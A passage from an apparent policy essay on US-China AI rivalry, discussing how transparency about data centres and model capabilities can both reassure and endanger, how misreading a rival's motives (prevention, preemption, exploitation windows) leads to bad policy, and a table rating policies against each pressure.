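Openness can reassure a rival, but the same information can help it plan an attack. A published list of a country's largest data centres would reduce suspicion of a secret project, but would also give an attacker a list of targets. Vaynman and Volpe's markers for military AI would help a careful attacker spare civilian services, but would show any attacker which systems to hit first. Governments could reduce the danger by publishing how capable their models are without revealing where they run or how they work. Even this could increase the danger if the published results showed a much larger lead than the rival had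 feared.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

A government that mistakes one pressure for another can choose a policy that makes matters worse. Suppose China fears that it is about to fall behind for good, and American officials mistake this preventive motive for fear of an attack. They assure Beijing that no strike is coming and start burying data centres to reduce the pressure to strike first. Neither step addresses the fear of decline, and the construction gives China a deadline for stopping the project, so it might attack before the sites are buried.

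Mistaking an exploitation window for preemptive pressure could be just as dangerous. If Chinese spies learned that an American company was about to replace its security system, they might use all their access at once to copy whatever they could. American officials might see the surge of intrusions and conclude that an attack was hours away. Shutting the intruders out would be enough, but the officials might put forces on alert, which could convince Beijing that an American attack was coming.

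A leader's own government could confuse a preventive motive with an exploitation window. Suppose a new model finds thousands of flaws in common software, and officials see the discovery mainly as a lead to protect. They classify the model and the list of flaws, so the software's makers don't learn what to fix. If a rival then steals the model, it can use the copy to find the same flaws, still unrepaired, in the software that hospitals and power grids run on. If the officials had treated the discovery as a capability that would soon expire, they would have used the time before the theft to get the flaws repaired.

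The table treats the two sides' preventive motives separately, since the laggard's comes from the leader's growing lead and the leader's comes from expected theft. A dash means the policy has little effect either way.

| Policy | Laggard's preventive motive | Leader's preventive motive | Preemptive pressure | Exploitation window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible promises not to dominate or strike first | Helps | – | Helps | – |
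| Shared benefits that depend on good behaviour | Helps | Unclear | – | – |
| Pacing that both sides can check | Helps | Helps | – | Helps |
| Pacing by the leader alone | Helps | Harms | – | Unclear |
| Stronger weight security | Harms | Helps | Unclear | Helps |
| Hardened and dispersed data centres | Harms | Unclear | Helps | – |
| Exposed data centres on both sides | Helps | Unclear | Harms | – |
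| Openness about capabilities | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Harms |
| Hotlines and better tracing of attacks | – | – | Helps | – |
| Early access and fast repairs for defenders | Unclear | Helps | Helps | Helps |
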